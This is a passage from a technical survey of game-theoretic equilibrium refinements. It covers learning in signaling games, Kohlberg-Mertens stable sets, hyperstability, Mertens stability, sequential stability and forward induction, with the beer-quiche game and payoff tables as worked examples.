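Fudenberg and He use the same kind of learning model as Clark and colleagues and also look for patiently stable patterns of play. Senders keep the same type for life, and receivers learn the sender's type after each meeting, so receivers base their beliefs about rare messages on senders who actually try them.

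The result depends on which types experiment more. Fudenberg and He call one type *more compatible* with a message than another if the message is strictly best for the first type whenever it is at least as good as the alternatives for the second. Surly senders are more compatible with beer than weak senders are, because if a weak sender is willing to drink beer despite the risk of a duel, a surly sender facing the same risk strictly prefers it. Surly senders therefore order beer at least as often as weak ones, so experienced receivers have no reason to think a beer drinker is more likely than average to be weak. They don't duel beer drinkers, and surly senders discover this, so pooling on quiche isn't patiently stable.

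The senders must be patient, as Fudenberg and He show with a simplified version of the game with In and Out, where one high type, one low type and one receiver play repeatedly. If the senders expect Down more often than Up and care only about the current period, both choose Out and learn nothing. If they are patient, the high type keeps trying In for at least as long as the low type, because her payoff from In is always 1 higher than the low type's. The receiver eventually sees the high type often enough to play Up. With one set of initial beliefs, this happens if senders value a payoff in the next period at least 92% as much as the same payoff now.

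Fudenberg and He also prove that, in generic equilibria where no player randomises, patient stability requires receivers to assign zero probability to equilibrium-dominated types. This supports Cho and Kreps's central assumption without requiring players to reason about speeches.

Learning's support for the intuitive criterion in beer and quiche may seem surprising after G(0), where learning gave forward induction little support because player 1 could use B to test player 2's response at little loss. In beer and quiche, a weak sender who already gets 3 from quiche has nothing to gain from finding out how receivers respond to beer. The senders who keep experimenting with beer are therefore the strong ones, and the intuitive criterion attributes beer to the same type.

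Clark and Fudenberg let senders add messages that don't affect payoffs, such as a claim about their type, so senders can actually make the speeches Cho and Kreps describe. They assume that receivers trust a claim until they have caught someone using it to lie, and that senders play far more often than receivers, as firms hire far more often than any one worker changes jobs. Every stable pattern is then a *justified communication equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, for each action the sender could take, there is a claim she could add that leads receivers to respond as if she were a *justified* type. A type is justified if some response would make her willing to take the action without making any other type strictly better off.

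This concept is stronger than the intuitive criterion, but it can be stronger or weaker than D1. In the hiring game, low-quality firms aren't justified, so the equilibrium in which nobody hires can't persist, although D1 allows it. Clark and Fudenberg then change the payoffs so that D1 rules out this equilibrium but it can persist in the learning model. Low effort now costs a high-quality firm 5 instead of 2, and no belief makes both high and low effort optimal for a worker. New workers trust a firm's claims and work hard, while experienced workers have mostly met low-quality firms and make little effort. If a fifth of workers make high effort and the rest low effort, low-quality firms break even by hiring and the others lose. Low-quality firms therefore go on experimenting the longest, which confirms the experienced workers' suspicions. D1 doesn't allow for this mix of high and low effort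 because it assumes that all receivers share one belief.

The stable patterns of this model don't have to be sequential equilibria, because receivers with different experience can respond to the same surprise in ways that no single belief would justify. Clark and Fudenberg conclude that none of the traditional refinements is necessary for stability under learning. Their own result also depends on trust, because implausible equilibria that even the intuitive criterion rejects can persist if receivers start out skeptical of every claim.

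In games where all types rank the receiver's responses the same way, including mixtures based on different beliefs, justified communication equilibrium essentially coincides with D1 and NWBR. In many of these games it selects the cheapest separating outcome, so learning supports the selection that Stiglitz criticised. His objection supposes that firms adjust their view of uneducated workers as soon as high-productivity workers have a reason to deviate, but in a large population a few deviations barely change that view. While firms still pay 1.9 to workers without education, a low-productivity worker would get only 1.85 by acquiring 0.15 units of education and claiming to be highly productive, so firms have good reason to believe the claim. High-productivity workers therefore keep leaving the pool, even though everyone would be better off if they all stayed.

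## Stable sets of equilibria

The belief tests for signaling games are simpler substitutes for Kohlberg and Mertens's theory of stability, which applies to every finite game and selects sets of equilibria. Kohlberg and Mertens chose sets because they found that no single equilibrium can meet all their requirements, and two small games show why.

### Why one equilibrium is not enough

In a game that Hillas and Kohlberg take from Kohlberg and Mertens, player 1 can collect 1 from player 2 for certain or gamble for stakes of 2. Player 2 loses whatever she wins, so the table lists only her payoffs:

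| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 1 |
| **M** | 2 | −2 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 |

Suppose player 1 first chooses between T and continuing. If she continues, she can choose M, B or a lottery Y, which gives T with probability a and M otherwise. Player 2 moves only if the result is M or B, and he can't tell which. Y is equivalent to a mixture of T and M, so the reduced normal form is the same for every a, and an invariant solution can't depend on a.

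The sequential equilibrium does depend on a. Let q be the probability that player 2 plays L. B gives player 1 a payoff of 2 − 4q, and Y gives her a + (1 − a)(4q − 2), which is at least as good as M if q is below 3/4. If player 2 expected Y he would play R, and she would prefer B. If he expected B he would play L, and she would prefer Y. She must therefore be indifferent between Y and B, which requires

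q = (4 − 3a) / (8 − 4a).

The value of q is 1/2 when a = 0, 5/12 when a = 1/2, and close to 1/4 when a is close to 1. Continuing is worth a/(2 − a) to player 1, which is less than 1, so she plays T in every tree. If the lottery is between T and B instead of T and M, q moves from 1/2 towards 3/4 in the same way. So no strategy for player 2 is part of a sequential equilibrium in all these trees.

In every Nash equilibrium of the table, player 1 plays T and q lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The set of these equilibria includes a sequential equilibrium of each tree, though no single equilibrium is sequential in every tree. All the equilibria in the set have the same outcome.

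The second conflict is between admissibility and the principle that deleting a dominated strategy should make no difference. Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate it with a game much like this one:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

T strictly dominates both M and B. If we delete B, L weakly dominates R, so only (T, L) is admissible, with payoffs (3, 0). If we delete M instead, R weakly dominates L, so only (T, R) is admissible, with payoffs (2, 0). No single equilibrium is admissible in both reduced games, but a set that contains (T, L) and (T, R) includes the admissible equilibrium of each.

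### What a set says about play

The second game also shows a possible drawback of using sets of equilibria as solutions, since its two equilibria give player 1 different payoffs. But the difference depends on a tie. Player 2 gets 0 after T whichever way he moves, although his move affects player 1's payoff. In trees with generic payoffs, all equilibria in a connected set have the same outcome, because the outcome varies continuously across the set and these trees have only finitely many Nash equilibrium outcomes. The equilibria in such a set can therefore differ only in what players would do after an unexpected move.

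Hillas and Kohlberg argue that it may be a mistake to ask for more. In one of their games, player 1 can play T, which ends the game with payoffs (3, 3), or B. After B, player 2 can play L, for (4, 1), or R, and after R player 1 chooses between U, for (0, 0), and D, for (2, 2). By backward induction, she would choose D, so player 2 would choose R, and she therefore plays T. But T is also her best move if player 2 would play L with any probability up to 1/2, so she doesn't need a more precise forecast. Player 2 has no firm basis for predicting her last move, because the argument that she would choose D assumes that she is rational and also implies that a rational player 1 would not have played B. Hillas and Kohlberg's solution is the whole set in which she plays T and L has probability at most 1/2.

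They call their understanding of the issue "very incomplete and sketchy". If a third player had to bet on what player 2 would do, the third player's best choice could vary within the set, so a vague forecast would no longer be enough.

Kohlberg and Mertens had six requirements for a solution concept:

1. Every game has at least one solution.
2. Each solution is a connected set of equilibria.
3. Each solution contains a backward-induction equilibrium, such as a sequential equilibrium, of every tree with the given table.
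4. The solutions depend only on the reduced normal form.
5. No solution contains a weakly dominated strategy.
6. Each solution contains a solution of the game that remains after deleting a weakly dominated strategy.

The word "contains" in the last requirement is what removes the contradiction between the two deletions.

### Three kinds of perturbation

Kohlberg and Mertens proposed three definitions with the same structure. Each considers closed sets of Nash equilibria such that every slightly perturbed version of the game has an equilibrium close to the set. A solution is a minimal set of this kind, meaning that no smaller closed set would do. The definitions differ in which perturbations they allow:

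| Solution | What the perturbation can change |
|---|---|
| **Hyperstable set** | Any payoffs in the table, or in any other table with the same reduced normal form |
| **Fully stable set** | The mixed strategies open to each player, who must choose from a convex polyhedron that contains only completely mixed strategies and nearly fills the original set |
| **Stable set** | The minimum probability with which each player must use each strategy |

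Mertens later used the name "stable set" for a different concept, so Kohlberg and Mertens's version is often called *KM-stable*.

Fully stable sets satisfy backward induction because some of the polyhedra build in Myerson's idea that worse mistakes are less likely. Let each corner of a player's polyhedron correspond to one ranking of her strategies, with the top strategy getting almost all the probability and each of the others getting ε times as much as the one above it. Her best choice is a ranking that matches her payoffs, so the resulting equilibrium is ε-proper. As ε shrinks, these equilibria approach a proper equilibrium in the fully stable set. A small change in payoffs can have the same effect as this restriction if the payoff table lists enough copies of each strategy, so hyperstable sets contain proper equilibria too.

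Both kinds of set can violate admissibility, however. Consider G(2) with player 2's payoffs changed so that R strictly dominates L:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **M** | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 2 plays R, so player 1 is indifferent between T and M. If we add any small amount to her payoff from (T, R), T becomes her only best reply. Every hyperstable set must therefore include (T, R), even though M weakly dominates T.

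A polyhedron can have the same effect by forcing player 1 to make larger mistakes when she aims for her better strategy. Suppose player 2 must play L with probability 0.001, which makes M worth 2.001 and T worth 2. Suppose also that player 1's closest available strategy to M puts probability 0.01 on B and 0.001 on T, while her closest to T puts probability 0.001 on each of M and B. Her expected payoff is about 1.991 from the first and 1.999 from the second, so she chooses the second. Every fully stable set must therefore also include (T, R).

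KM-stability doesn't allow this, because a player's minimum probabilities are the same whichever strategy she favors. The risk of playing B by mistake then lowers her payoff equally in both cases, so M still gives her a higher payoff. More generally, no equilibrium in a KM-stable set puts positive probability on a weakly dominated strategy. Minimality implies that every equilibrium in the set is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games, since otherwise one could remove it and nearby equilibria from the set. In a perturbed game the opponents play every strategy with positive probability, so a weakly dominated strategy is never a best reply and gets only its minimum probability, which goes to zero in the limit.

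### Hyperstability and the index

Checking hyperstability from the definition would mean testing every small change in the payoffs of infinitely many tables. In *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, Pahl and Pimienta (2024) found a much simpler method for two-player trees with generic payoffs. They proved that a component of the Nash equilibria (a connected set of equilibria that isn't part of a larger connected set) is hyperstable exactly when its index isn't zero. The *index* is a whole number that topology assigns to each component. According to Govindan and Wilson, Pahl and Pimienta have since extended the theorem to any number of players.

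Two facts are often enough to find the index: the indexes of all the components add up to 1, and a *strict* equilibrium, in which any player who changed strategy alone would do worse, has index 1. In Pahl and Pimienta's example, player 1 can stay out, for (2, 2), or enter a game in which the players get (3, 1) or (1, 3) if they coordinate and nothing if they don't. Entering and coordinating on (3, 1) is a strict equilibrium, so its index is 1. The only other component consists of the equilibria in which player 1 stays out, so its index is 0. For x below 2, the same calculation gives index 0 to the set of equilibria of G(x) in which player 1 plays T.

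Pahl and Pimienta's proof shows how a small perturbation can remove the second component. With a small probability ε, chance puts the players directly into an altered version of the game that follows entry, and player 2 can't tell whether chance or player 1 brought him there. If player 1 stays out whenever she has the choice, player 2 knows when he moves that chance brought him there, so the players must be in equilibrium in the altered game. Pahl and Pimienta construct an altered game that has no equilibrium in which player 2's behavior would keep player 1 out. This is possible because the original game after entry has two such equilibria, whose indexes of 1 and −1 cancel. Both can therefore be removed together, much as flattening a bump in a curve can remove the two points where it crosses a line.

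Hyperstability and stability can disagree when indexes cancel. In van Damme's game from the discussion of forward induction, player 1 can stop, for (2, 2), or continue to a game whose equilibrium (U, L) would give her 3. The equilibria in which she stops form one component with index 0. Hillas and Kohlberg point out that this component contains two separate stable sets, with player 2 mixing L and C in one and C and R in the other. They think it unwarranted to reject stopping only because the indexes of two well-behaved sets sum to zero.

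### What survives the deletion of strategies

A KM-stable set S contains a KM-stable set of the game that remains after we delete a strategy d, if d is weakly dominated or if it is not a best reply to any equilibrium in S. The proof relies on the requirement that S survive all small trembles:

1. No equilibrium in S uses d, so S is also a set of equilibria of the smaller game.
2. Take any small trembles for the smaller game. Extend them to the original game by giving d a minimum probability η that is much smaller still. Since S is stable, this perturbed game has an equilibrium close to S.
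3. In that equilibrium d has probability η and no more. If d is weakly dominated, it can't be a best reply to opponents who use all their strategies. If it is never a best reply in S, it is also not a best reply to anything sufficiently close to S.
4. Keep the other trembles fixed and let η go to zero. The equilibria approach an equilibrium of the perturbed smaller game that is still close to S.

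S therefore has the required property in the smaller game and contains a minimal set with that property. The case where d is never a best reply is a version of forward induction, since the other players can rule out moves that could not benefit anyone who expected an equilibrium in S. The NWBR test for signaling games comes from this case.

In the game where the order of deletion mattered, the KM-stable set consists of (T, L) and (T, R). It must include both because player 2 prefers L when player 1's trembles favor M, but prefers R when they favor B. Deleting B leaves (T, L) as a stable set, and deleting M leaves (T, R). The original set contains both.

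The theorem also settles G(x) for every x up to 2. T strictly dominates B, so we can delete B:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **M** | 3, 3 | x, 0 |

L now weakly dominates R. After we delete R, M gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and T gives her 2. Every KM-stable set of G(x) must therefore contain (M, L). This equilibrium is also strict and survives all small trembles by itself, so by minimality {(M, L)} is the only KM-stable set.

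The earlier arguments against (T, R) varied with x, but stability rules it out for the same reason throughout this range. (T, R) requires trembles that make B much likelier than M, and a stable set must also survive trembles that make M much likelier than B.

### Gul's example and the failure of backward induction

KM-stability doesn't meet all six requirements. In the gambling game at the start of this section, suppose player 1's trembles favor M. Player 2 would then prefer R, and against R player 1 would prefer B. In the only equilibrium of the perturbed game, she plays B just often enough to make player 2 indifferent, which she is willing to do only if B and T give her the same payoff. That requires q = 1/4. If her trembles favor B, the same argument gives q = 3/4. The KM-stable set consists of these two isolated points, so it isn't connected. It also leaves out q = 1/2, the only sequential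 equilibrium when player 1 first chooses whether to play T or continue, and then chooses between M and B.

The omission matters little here because both points have the same outcome as the sequential equilibrium. Kohlberg and Mertens also published a more serious example, which they credited to Faruk Gul. Hillas and Kohlberg report that in Gul's game, a stable set has a different outcome from the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

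A guessing game with three players shows how this can happen. Player 1 can play T, for a payoff of 2, or continue and choose M or B. Players 2 and 3 then separately guess which she chose, and each earns 1 for a correct guess. Player 1's payoffs after continuing are:

| | Both guess M | Both guess B | Guesses differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 6 |

If player 1 were more likely to choose M than B after continuing, players 2 and 3 would both guess M, and she would switch to B. The same argument applies if B were more likely, so in equilibrium she chooses each with probability 1/2. She is indifferent only if the probabilities with which players 2 and 3 guess M add up to 1, in which case their guesses differ at least half of the time. She therefore expects at least 3.25 from continuing, so she continues in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

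Yet there is a KM-stable set in which player 1 plays T. It has two members, one in which both of the other players would guess M and one in which both would guess B. If player 1's trembles favor M, both guess M, she can get at most about 1 by continuing, and she plays T. If her trembles favor B, both guess B and she again plays T. Every perturbed game has an equilibrium close to at least one of the two members, but neither member alone satisfies this condition.

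This game depends on the coincidence that players 2 and 3 have exactly the same incentives. If player 3 guessed M only when its probability was at least 0.51, some trembles would make the two guesses differ, and player 1 would want to continue.

### Letting the trembles respond

In KM-stability, we fix the trembles first and then look for an equilibrium. Suppose instead that player 1's trembles in the guessing game depend on the guesses, favouring B when both of the others guess M and M when both guess B. In either case both guessers would want to change their guess, so no equilibrium remains close to the set. Backward induction requires this kind of dependence, because when both of the others guess M, B gives player 1 a higher payoff than M, so she would choose B if she did continue.

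Hillas (1990), in *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, allowed such responses by perturbing the *best-reply correspondence*, the rule that gives each player's best replies to every combination of strategies the others might use. In an equilibrium, everyone's strategy is a best reply to the rest. Hillas's stable sets must survive small changes to this rule, and the changes can differ from one combination to another. He presented this definition as meeting all of Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements, and showed that there is little freedom in how to measure whether a change is small.

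Hillas and Kohlberg note, however, that the original paper had a problem with invariance and an error in its proof of forward induction. *On the Relation Among Some Definitions of Strategic Stability* gave correct proofs of some of the results and showed that Hillas's requirement is weaker than Mertens's. *Independence of inadmissible strategies and best reply stability* (Hillas, Jansen and colleagues, 2003) later gave a direct proof of the iterated dominance and forward induction properties.

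Mertens (1989) kept Kohlberg and Mertens's trembles but imposed a stronger requirement on the equilibria that survive them. In the gambling game, let r be the share of player 1's trembles that goes to M. The equilibria have q = 3/4 when r is below 1/2 and q = 1/4 when it is above. At r = 1/2, player 2 is indifferent, and any q from 1/4 to 3/4 gives an equilibrium. If we plot q against r, the equilibria form an unbroken line from r = 0 to r = 1, with a vertical stretch at r = 1/2.

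In the guessing game, the corresponding line is broken. Both players guess B when r is below 1/2 and M when it is above. At r = 1/2 they are indifferent, but moving from one pair of guesses to the other would take them through combinations at which player 1 prefers to continue. KM-stability requires only some equilibrium above each value of r. Mertens requires a connected piece that covers the whole range, so he rejects this set. In the gambling game, his requirement adds the vertical stretch, which includes the sequential equilibrium at q = 1/2.

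With more players and strategies, the trembles have many dimensions, and a connected piece can cover them all and still be too fragile. Mertens therefore added a condition called *essentiality*. In the gambling game, nobody could push the unbroken line onto the two endpoints, r = 0 and r = 1, without tearing it or moving its ends. Essentiality requires something similar in any number of dimensions. Govindan and Wilson explain that this guarantees an equilibrium even when the trembles depend continuously on the equilibrium itself, which the guessing game lacked. It follows, they explain, that the set contains a proper equilibrium.

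Even this version of the condition doesn't guarantee invariance, so Mertens used a stricter one from algebraic topology. Each equilibrium in the piece counts as +1 or −1, and the total must be the same nonzero number for almost every small tremble. The total can be an ordinary number or its remainder after division by a prime. *Stable Equilibria*, the 1991 sequel to Mertens's paper, showed that these are essentially the only options if the solutions of two unrelated games are to stay the same when the games are described as one large game. Govindan and Wilson prefer ordinary numbers because they see no intuitive reason to reject a set whose total is 2, as counting with remainders after division by 2 would.

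Mertens's stable sets meet all six requirements and some others. They don't change if the game includes onlookers whose choices don't affect the original players, or if two people split one player's decisions that can never both arise in the same play of the game. Kohlberg and Mertens knew of a simpler repair, which Hillas developed independently. It enlarges the class of trembles just enough to secure backward induction, but the resulting sets can change when a player's decisions are split in this way. *An equivalent definition of stable Equilibria* (Govindan and Mertens, 2004) showed that Mertens's sets can also be described through best replies, which brings his approach closer to Hillas's.

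Mertens wrote that his reformulation typically gives the same solutions as the original, except in "made up" examples. The guessing game, whose two players have identical incentives, fits that description. But guaranteeing backward induction in every game requires the stronger definition, which is hard to use.

### Stability in practice

Govindan and Wilson favor Mertens's concept but call checking it in applications "a forbidding task", because one has to construct the equilibria of all the perturbed games and then work out the topology of the result. As shortcuts, they suggest deleting dominated strategies and applying forward induction, keeping only connected sets of admissible equilibria, and then looking for a particular perturbation that eliminates some of those. Economists have used such combinations to study voting and the chain-store paradox.

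KM-stable sets are not much easier to find. Dilmé (2024) explains in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes* that a tree can have so many candidate sets of equilibria that finding a stable one by ruling out the rest is seldom feasible. A direct proof must show that the set survives every tremble and that no smaller set does. In games with generic payoffs one can look for a single stable outcome instead, but many economic models aren't generic because they assume, for example, that messages cost nothing or that money enters everyone's payoff in the same way.

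Dilmé's own concept always selects single outcomes. He starts from a new description of sequential equilibrium. An outcome is sequential if, for *some* sequence of vanishing trembles, the perturbed games have strategy profiles whose outcomes converge to it and in which every move is optimal to within a margin that also vanishes. An outcome is *sequentially stable* if this holds for *every* sequence of vanishing trembles. As in Kreps and Wilson's definition, the trembles apply to single moves at each information set, so there is no need to consider complete plans.

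The vanishing margin makes single outcomes possible. Suppose player 1 decides which of two choices player 2 will face, and in both, player 1's payoff is 1 if player 2 makes the right move and 0 if player 2 makes a mistake. Player 1 strictly prefers the choice where player 2 is less likely to make a mistake, and which one that is depends on the trembles, so no outcome is exactly optimal under all of them. But the difference in her expected payoff between the two options goes to zero with the trembles, so Dilmé accepts either outcome.

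Every finite game has a sequentially stable outcome, and every such outcome is the outcome of a sequential equilibrium, so the concept avoids the failure in Gul's example. It also satisfies a form of forward induction. A sequentially stable outcome remains sequentially stable after deleting a move that isn't optimal in any sequential equilibrium with that outcome. Analysts can replace a subgame that has only one sequential outcome with that outcome. In signaling games, the sequentially stable outcomes pass Cho and Kreps's tests, and for generic payoffs they are the same as the KM-stable outcomes.

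Existence also simplifies proofs. If some sequence of trembles leads to only one outcome, that outcome must be the only sequentially stable one. In the original tree of G(x), trembles that make M nine times as likely as B lead player 2 to play L and player 1 to play M. So (M, L) is the only sequentially stable outcome, and no other trembles need to be checked.

To gain this convenience, Dilmé gives up two of Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements. Sequentially stable outcomes can involve weakly dominated strategies, because a loss that vanishes with the trembles is ignored. In Mertens's voting game, voting for the other player remains acceptable because its disadvantage disappears as the chance of a wrong decision goes to zero. Dilmé replies that admissibility is fragile. In his example, player 1 can secure 1 or rely on player 2, who will also give her 1 unless he makes a mistake. Relying on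 player 2 is weakly dominated, but for any small trembles, a slightly higher payoff would make it the better choice.

The other sacrifice is invariance to coalescing, as the two versions of G(x) show. When x is between 1 and 2, sequential stability, unlike sequential equilibrium, rejects T in both trees. When x is between 0 and 1, sequential stability, but not sequential equilibrium, gives different results in the two trees. It still rejects T in the original tree. In the split tree, however, player 2 can treat player 1's decision to continue as a mistake and expect her to choose B next, because B is her better choice if he plays R. No tremble in her first choice affects this reasoning, so T is sequentially stable.

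Dilmé proved that the order in which one draws simultaneous moves doesn't affect which outcomes are sequentially stable, and he regards this as the basic form of invariance that most economists agree on. But in a tree where the players choose complete plans simultaneously, every Nash equilibrium outcome is sequentially stable. Sequential stability is therefore useful only to someone who thinks, as Selten did, that the tree contains information that the table lacks.

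The table compares these concepts. For those that select a single equilibrium or outcome, iterated dominance means that the solution uses no dominated strategy and remains a solution after one deletes such a strategy.

| Concept | What it selects | Backward induction | Invariance | Admissibility | Iterated dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sequential equilibrium** | One equilibrium | Yes | No | No | No |
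| **Proper equilibrium** | One equilibrium | Yes | Not to added lotteries | Yes | No |
| **Hyperstable set** | A set | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **KM-stable set** | A set, sometimes of isolated points | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Hillas's stable set** | A set | Yes | With some problems | Yes | Yes |
| **Mertens's stable set** | A connected set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Sequentially stable outcome** | One outcome | Yes | Only to the order of simultaneous moves | No | For strict dominance only |

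## What backward induction and invariance imply together

The beer-quiche game shows how Cho and Kreps's objection to implausible beliefs is connected to Kohlberg and Mertens's objection that redrawing a game's tree can change its sequential equilibria. If we require an outcome to come from a sequential equilibrium in every tree with the same reduced normal form, we can rule out pooling on quiche without assuming anything about how the receiver interprets an unexpected order.

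### One sender who plans ahead

Let the sender choose a complete plan before she learns whether she is weak or surly. This leaves the payoff table unchanged. Her expected payoffs depend on when the receiver duels:

| Sender's plan | Never | After quiche only | After beer only | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both quiche** | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| **Weak beer, surly quiche** | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
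| **Weak quiche, surly beer** | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| **Both beer** | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When both types order quiche, the receiver deters beer by planning to duel anyone who orders it. Against that plan, the sender loses less in expectation by mistakenly ordering beer when weak and quiche when surly than by doing the reverse, so pooling on quiche is proper as well as sequential.

We can add a redundant plan, a lottery that selects "both quiche" with probability 3/4 and "weak quiche, surly beer" with probability 1/4. Its payoffs in the four columns are 2.325, 0.775, 1.875 and 0.325, each higher than the payoff from "weak beer, surly quiche" in the same column. We then draw the tree so that the sender first decides whether to choose "both quiche" and, if not, picks one of the other three plans or the lottery.

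At that second choice, "weak beer, surly quiche" is strictly dominated, so sequential rationality rules it out even if the sender never expects to reach that choice. In each remaining plan, surly senders order beer at least as often as weak ones. Since 90% of senders are surly, a receiver who sees beer must believe that the sender is surly with probability at least 0.9. He therefore doesn't duel, and the sender can get 3.0 from "weak quiche, surly beer" instead of 2.1 from pooling on quiche, so pooling on quiche isn't a sequential equilibrium of this tree.

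The odds in the lottery could be different, since any probability of "both quiche" between 2/3 and 26/27 makes the lottery strictly better than "weak beer, surly quiche". The reason is the same as in G(0), where a lottery included a serious mistake with such low probability that the expected loss was small.

### Why pooling on beer survives

Lotteries might also seem to eliminate pooling on beer, since they can make the expected loss from any mistake small. The receiver duels after quiche in that equilibrium because he thinks that only weak senders order it. Suppose the sender can also choose a lottery that picks "both beer" with probability 0.98 and "weak beer, surly quiche" otherwise. Against a receiver who always duels after quiche, the lottery lowers the sender's expected payoff by only 0.054, while "weak quiche, surly beer" lowers it by 0.1. The lottery is now the mistake with the smallest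 loss, and only surly senders order quiche under it, so quiche suggests a surly sender.

But the receiver can adjust. If he duels after quiche with probability d, the two mistakes cost:

- 0.018(1 + 2d) for the lottery
- 0.1(2d − 1) for "weak quiche, surly beer".

The two strategies give the sender equal payoffs when d is about 0.72. The sender is then willing to mix between them so that quiche is equally likely to come from either type, which makes the receiver willing to duel with that probability. Both types still prefer beer, so the outcome survives, although the receiver's plan has changed.

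No such adjustment supports pooling on quiche. To deter surly senders, the receiver must duel after beer with probability at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2, surly senders lose nothing by ordering beer, but weak senders still lose 2. A less aggressive receiver therefore reduces the surly senders' loss relative to the weak senders' loss, whereas supporting the equilibrium would require the opposite. The intuitive criterion uses this asymmetry, since weak senders can't gain from beer whatever the receiver does.

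Govindan and Wilson (2006), in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, showed that if an outcome of a generic signaling game is not stable, adding a single lottery as a redundant plan produces a table in which no proper equilibrium has that outcome. Their lottery nearly always follows the equilibrium plan, but occasionally one type sends the unexpected message instead. Choosing how often each type deviates can produce any belief about who sent the message. To make a beer drinker equally likely to be weak or surly, for instance, the lottery must make weak senders deviate nine times as often, because surly senders are nine times as common. If the belief is that the sender is surly, the construction gives the lottery used above.

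Cho and Kreps wrote that an intuitive story for the full strength of stability was "beyond our powers to offer". Govindan and Wilson reply that the story is less mysterious once one accepts invariance. That is fair, but the argument then depends on invariance. Anyone who doubts that a redundant lottery is harmless has no more reason than before to accept NWBR, the strongest of the belief tests.

### When the types are separate players

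The calculation depends on a sender who makes plans for both types. In Kohlberg and Mertens's version of the game, the weak and surly senders are separate players, so no single player controls both orders and the lottery is unavailable. We could give the weak player a lottery between quiche and beer, but she could still make mistakes far more often than the surly player without violating consistency, so pooling on quiche remains a sequential equilibrium however we redraw the tree.

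Stability still rules out the equilibrium in which everyone orders quiche. Beer is never a best reply for the weak player in that equilibrium, so we can delete it from the weak player's strategies, and the receiver must then attribute beer to the surly player. But the derivation of this result from backward induction and invariance fails when we treat the weak and surly types as separate players.

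Sobel, Stole and Zapater (1990), in *Fixed-Equilibrium Rationalizability in Signaling Games*, compared treating the sender's types as separate players with treating them as one player. They replaced the equilibrium with a sure payment equal to what each type gets in it, then repeatedly deleted strategies that no reasonable expectation could justify. If the types are separate players, the equilibria in which every type may still take the payment are exactly those that pass the repeated intuitive criterion. Fewer equilibria survive when the types are one player, because they must then share one expectation about what the receiver will do.

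The game with In and Out from the discussion of divinity illustrates the difference. The two types are equally likely, and In always gives the high type 1 more than the low type. If the sender is a single player, "In only if low" is always worse than "In only if high". The receiver must therefore think that In comes from a high type with probability at least 1/2. That is enough for him to play Up, so pooling on Out fails. If the types are separate players, a low type who expects Up can choose In while a high type who expects Down chooses Out. The receiver may then attribute In to the low type, and pooling on Out survives.

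Which version is right depends on the application. A person who might turn out to be surly or weak could plan for both cases. But Spence's workers already know their productivity, and none of them ever chose a plan for both types. Hillas and Kohlberg hold that when two decisions can't both arise, it shouldn't matter whether one person or two make them. This view would settle the question, but it is a requirement beyond invariance to redrawing the tree.

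### Forward induction as a theorem

Hillas and Kohlberg conjectured that backward induction and invariance together imply forward induction. Govindan and Wilson (2009), in *On Forward Induction*, proved a version for two players. Their definition of forward induction uses two other terms:

- A *weakly sequential equilibrium* uses Reny's weaker form of sequential rationality, which applies only at information sets that a player's own strategy doesn't rule out.
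- A pure strategy is *relevant* for an outcome if some weakly sequential equilibrium with that outcome makes it optimal at every information set it doesn't rule out.

They say that an outcome satisfies forward induction if some weakly sequential equilibrium produces it and, at any information set that relevant strategies can reach, the player who moves there believes that the others are playing relevant strategies. In a signaling game, a strategy is relevant if it is a best response to the receiver's strategy in some equilibrium with the given outcome (Du 2023, *Signaling Games*).

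Pooling on quiche fails this test. When the receiver duels after beer with probability 1/2, "weak quiche, surly beer" yields 2.1, the same as "both quiche", so it is relevant. The two plans in which weak senders order beer are irrelevant, because they yield at most 1.9 when the receiver duels often enough after beer to deter surly senders from ordering it. A receiver who sees beer must therefore be certain that the sender is surly. The same test rules out T in G(0). M is relevant because it yields 2 if player 2 plays L with probability 2/3, but B is irrelevant because it never yields more than 1.

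Govindan and Wilson prove that, in two-player games with perfect recall and generic payoffs, an outcome satisfies forward induction if every game with the same reduced normal form has a sequential equilibrium with an equivalent outcome. Equivalently, if an outcome can be supported only by beliefs that give weight to irrelevant strategies, then some game with the same reduced normal form has no sequential equilibrium with an equivalent outcome. The theorem uses sequential equilibrium as Kreps and Wilson defined it, so anyone who accepts that concept and invariance must also accept this form of forward induction for these games.

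They need not accept every form of forward induction, however. Van Damme thought that if player 1 gave up (2, 2) in his example, player 2 should expect the equilibrium (U, L). But U and D are both relevant there, since for each of them player 2 has a reply that makes it exactly as good for player 1 as stopping and gives her nothing better. Player 2 may therefore believe that player 1 chose either one, and stopping passes Govindan and Wilson's test.

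As Zheng (2017) points out in *Strong Forward Induction*, the definition also allows players to consider a dominated strategy more likely than one that dominates it. For example, if T paid player 1 a sure 4 in G(1.5), neither M nor B would be relevant. If player 1 unexpectedly did not choose T, player 2 could then assume B, although M strictly dominates it. Zheng proposes a stronger definition to prevent this.

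*On Forward Induction* (Wilson and Govindan, 2007), an earlier working paper, considers a set of equilibria of a two-player game. It shows that if the set includes a proper equilibrium of every game with the same reduced normal form, it also includes a proper equilibrium of the game that remains after deleting strategies that are not best replies to any equilibrium in the set. With more players, the proof needs stronger versions of invariance and properness.

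### How onlookers can block the argument

With more than two players, onlookers can make the argument fail, as they did when they made (T, R) sequential in the two-step tree of G(1.5). Kohlberg and Mertens described this problem in an appendix to their 1986 paper. In beer and quiche, the sender and receiver have four plans each, so we add sixteen onlookers, one for each cell of the table. Each onlooker gets 1 if play ends in their cell and 0 otherwise.

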